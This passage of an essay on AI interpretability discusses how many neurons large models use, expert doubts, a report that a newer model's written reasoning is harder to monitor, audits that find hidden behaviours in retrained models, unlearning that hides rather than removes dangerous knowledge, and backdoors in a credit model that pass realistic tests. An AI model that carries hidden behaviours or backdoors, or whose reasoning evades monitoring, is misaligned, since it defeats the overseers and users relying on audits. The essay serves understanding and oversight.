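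Even if each neuron has only one job, people are still a long way from understanding the whole model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models. Within each of four model families, larger models needed more neurons for each token, though a smaller share of their total. The biggest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest, so there is more to read even if each neuron is legible. *Media Monitor* also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the workings of the best models. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of the earlier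 GPT-5.6 Sol.

Even partial progress in interpreting models makes inscrutability a poor protection. In their second article, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in retrained models. They also examined "unlearning", which is supposed to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and found that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead. Anyone who downloads such a model can look for that knowledge with the same tools, or with tools developed after its release.

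Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, had already argued that people accept inscrutability too readily. Burrell traced one form of opacity to the scale of machine learning, but Kroll sees it as a choice by whoever builds and runs a system. Those people must have had reasons for deciding that the system was fit for some purpose, and others can ask for those reasons and test them. For example, a credit model might learn that well-dressed borrowers repay their loans. Anyone can see that clothes don't make a person creditworthy, and that the lender should reject the model, without tracing its calculations. Kroll would call it malpractice for a company to use a system it can't justify.

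The argument is strongest for models with one clear purpose, such as deciding on loans. It is harder to apply to a language model that people use for thousands of purposes its developer never considered. It also doesn't remove the danger of a planted backdoor, since the bank's model would pass any realistic test of its decisions. But Kroll wants companies to document how they designed and built a system, as well as how it performs. A bank that checked where its supplier's random numbers came from could prevent a backdoor that it would never find in the weights.
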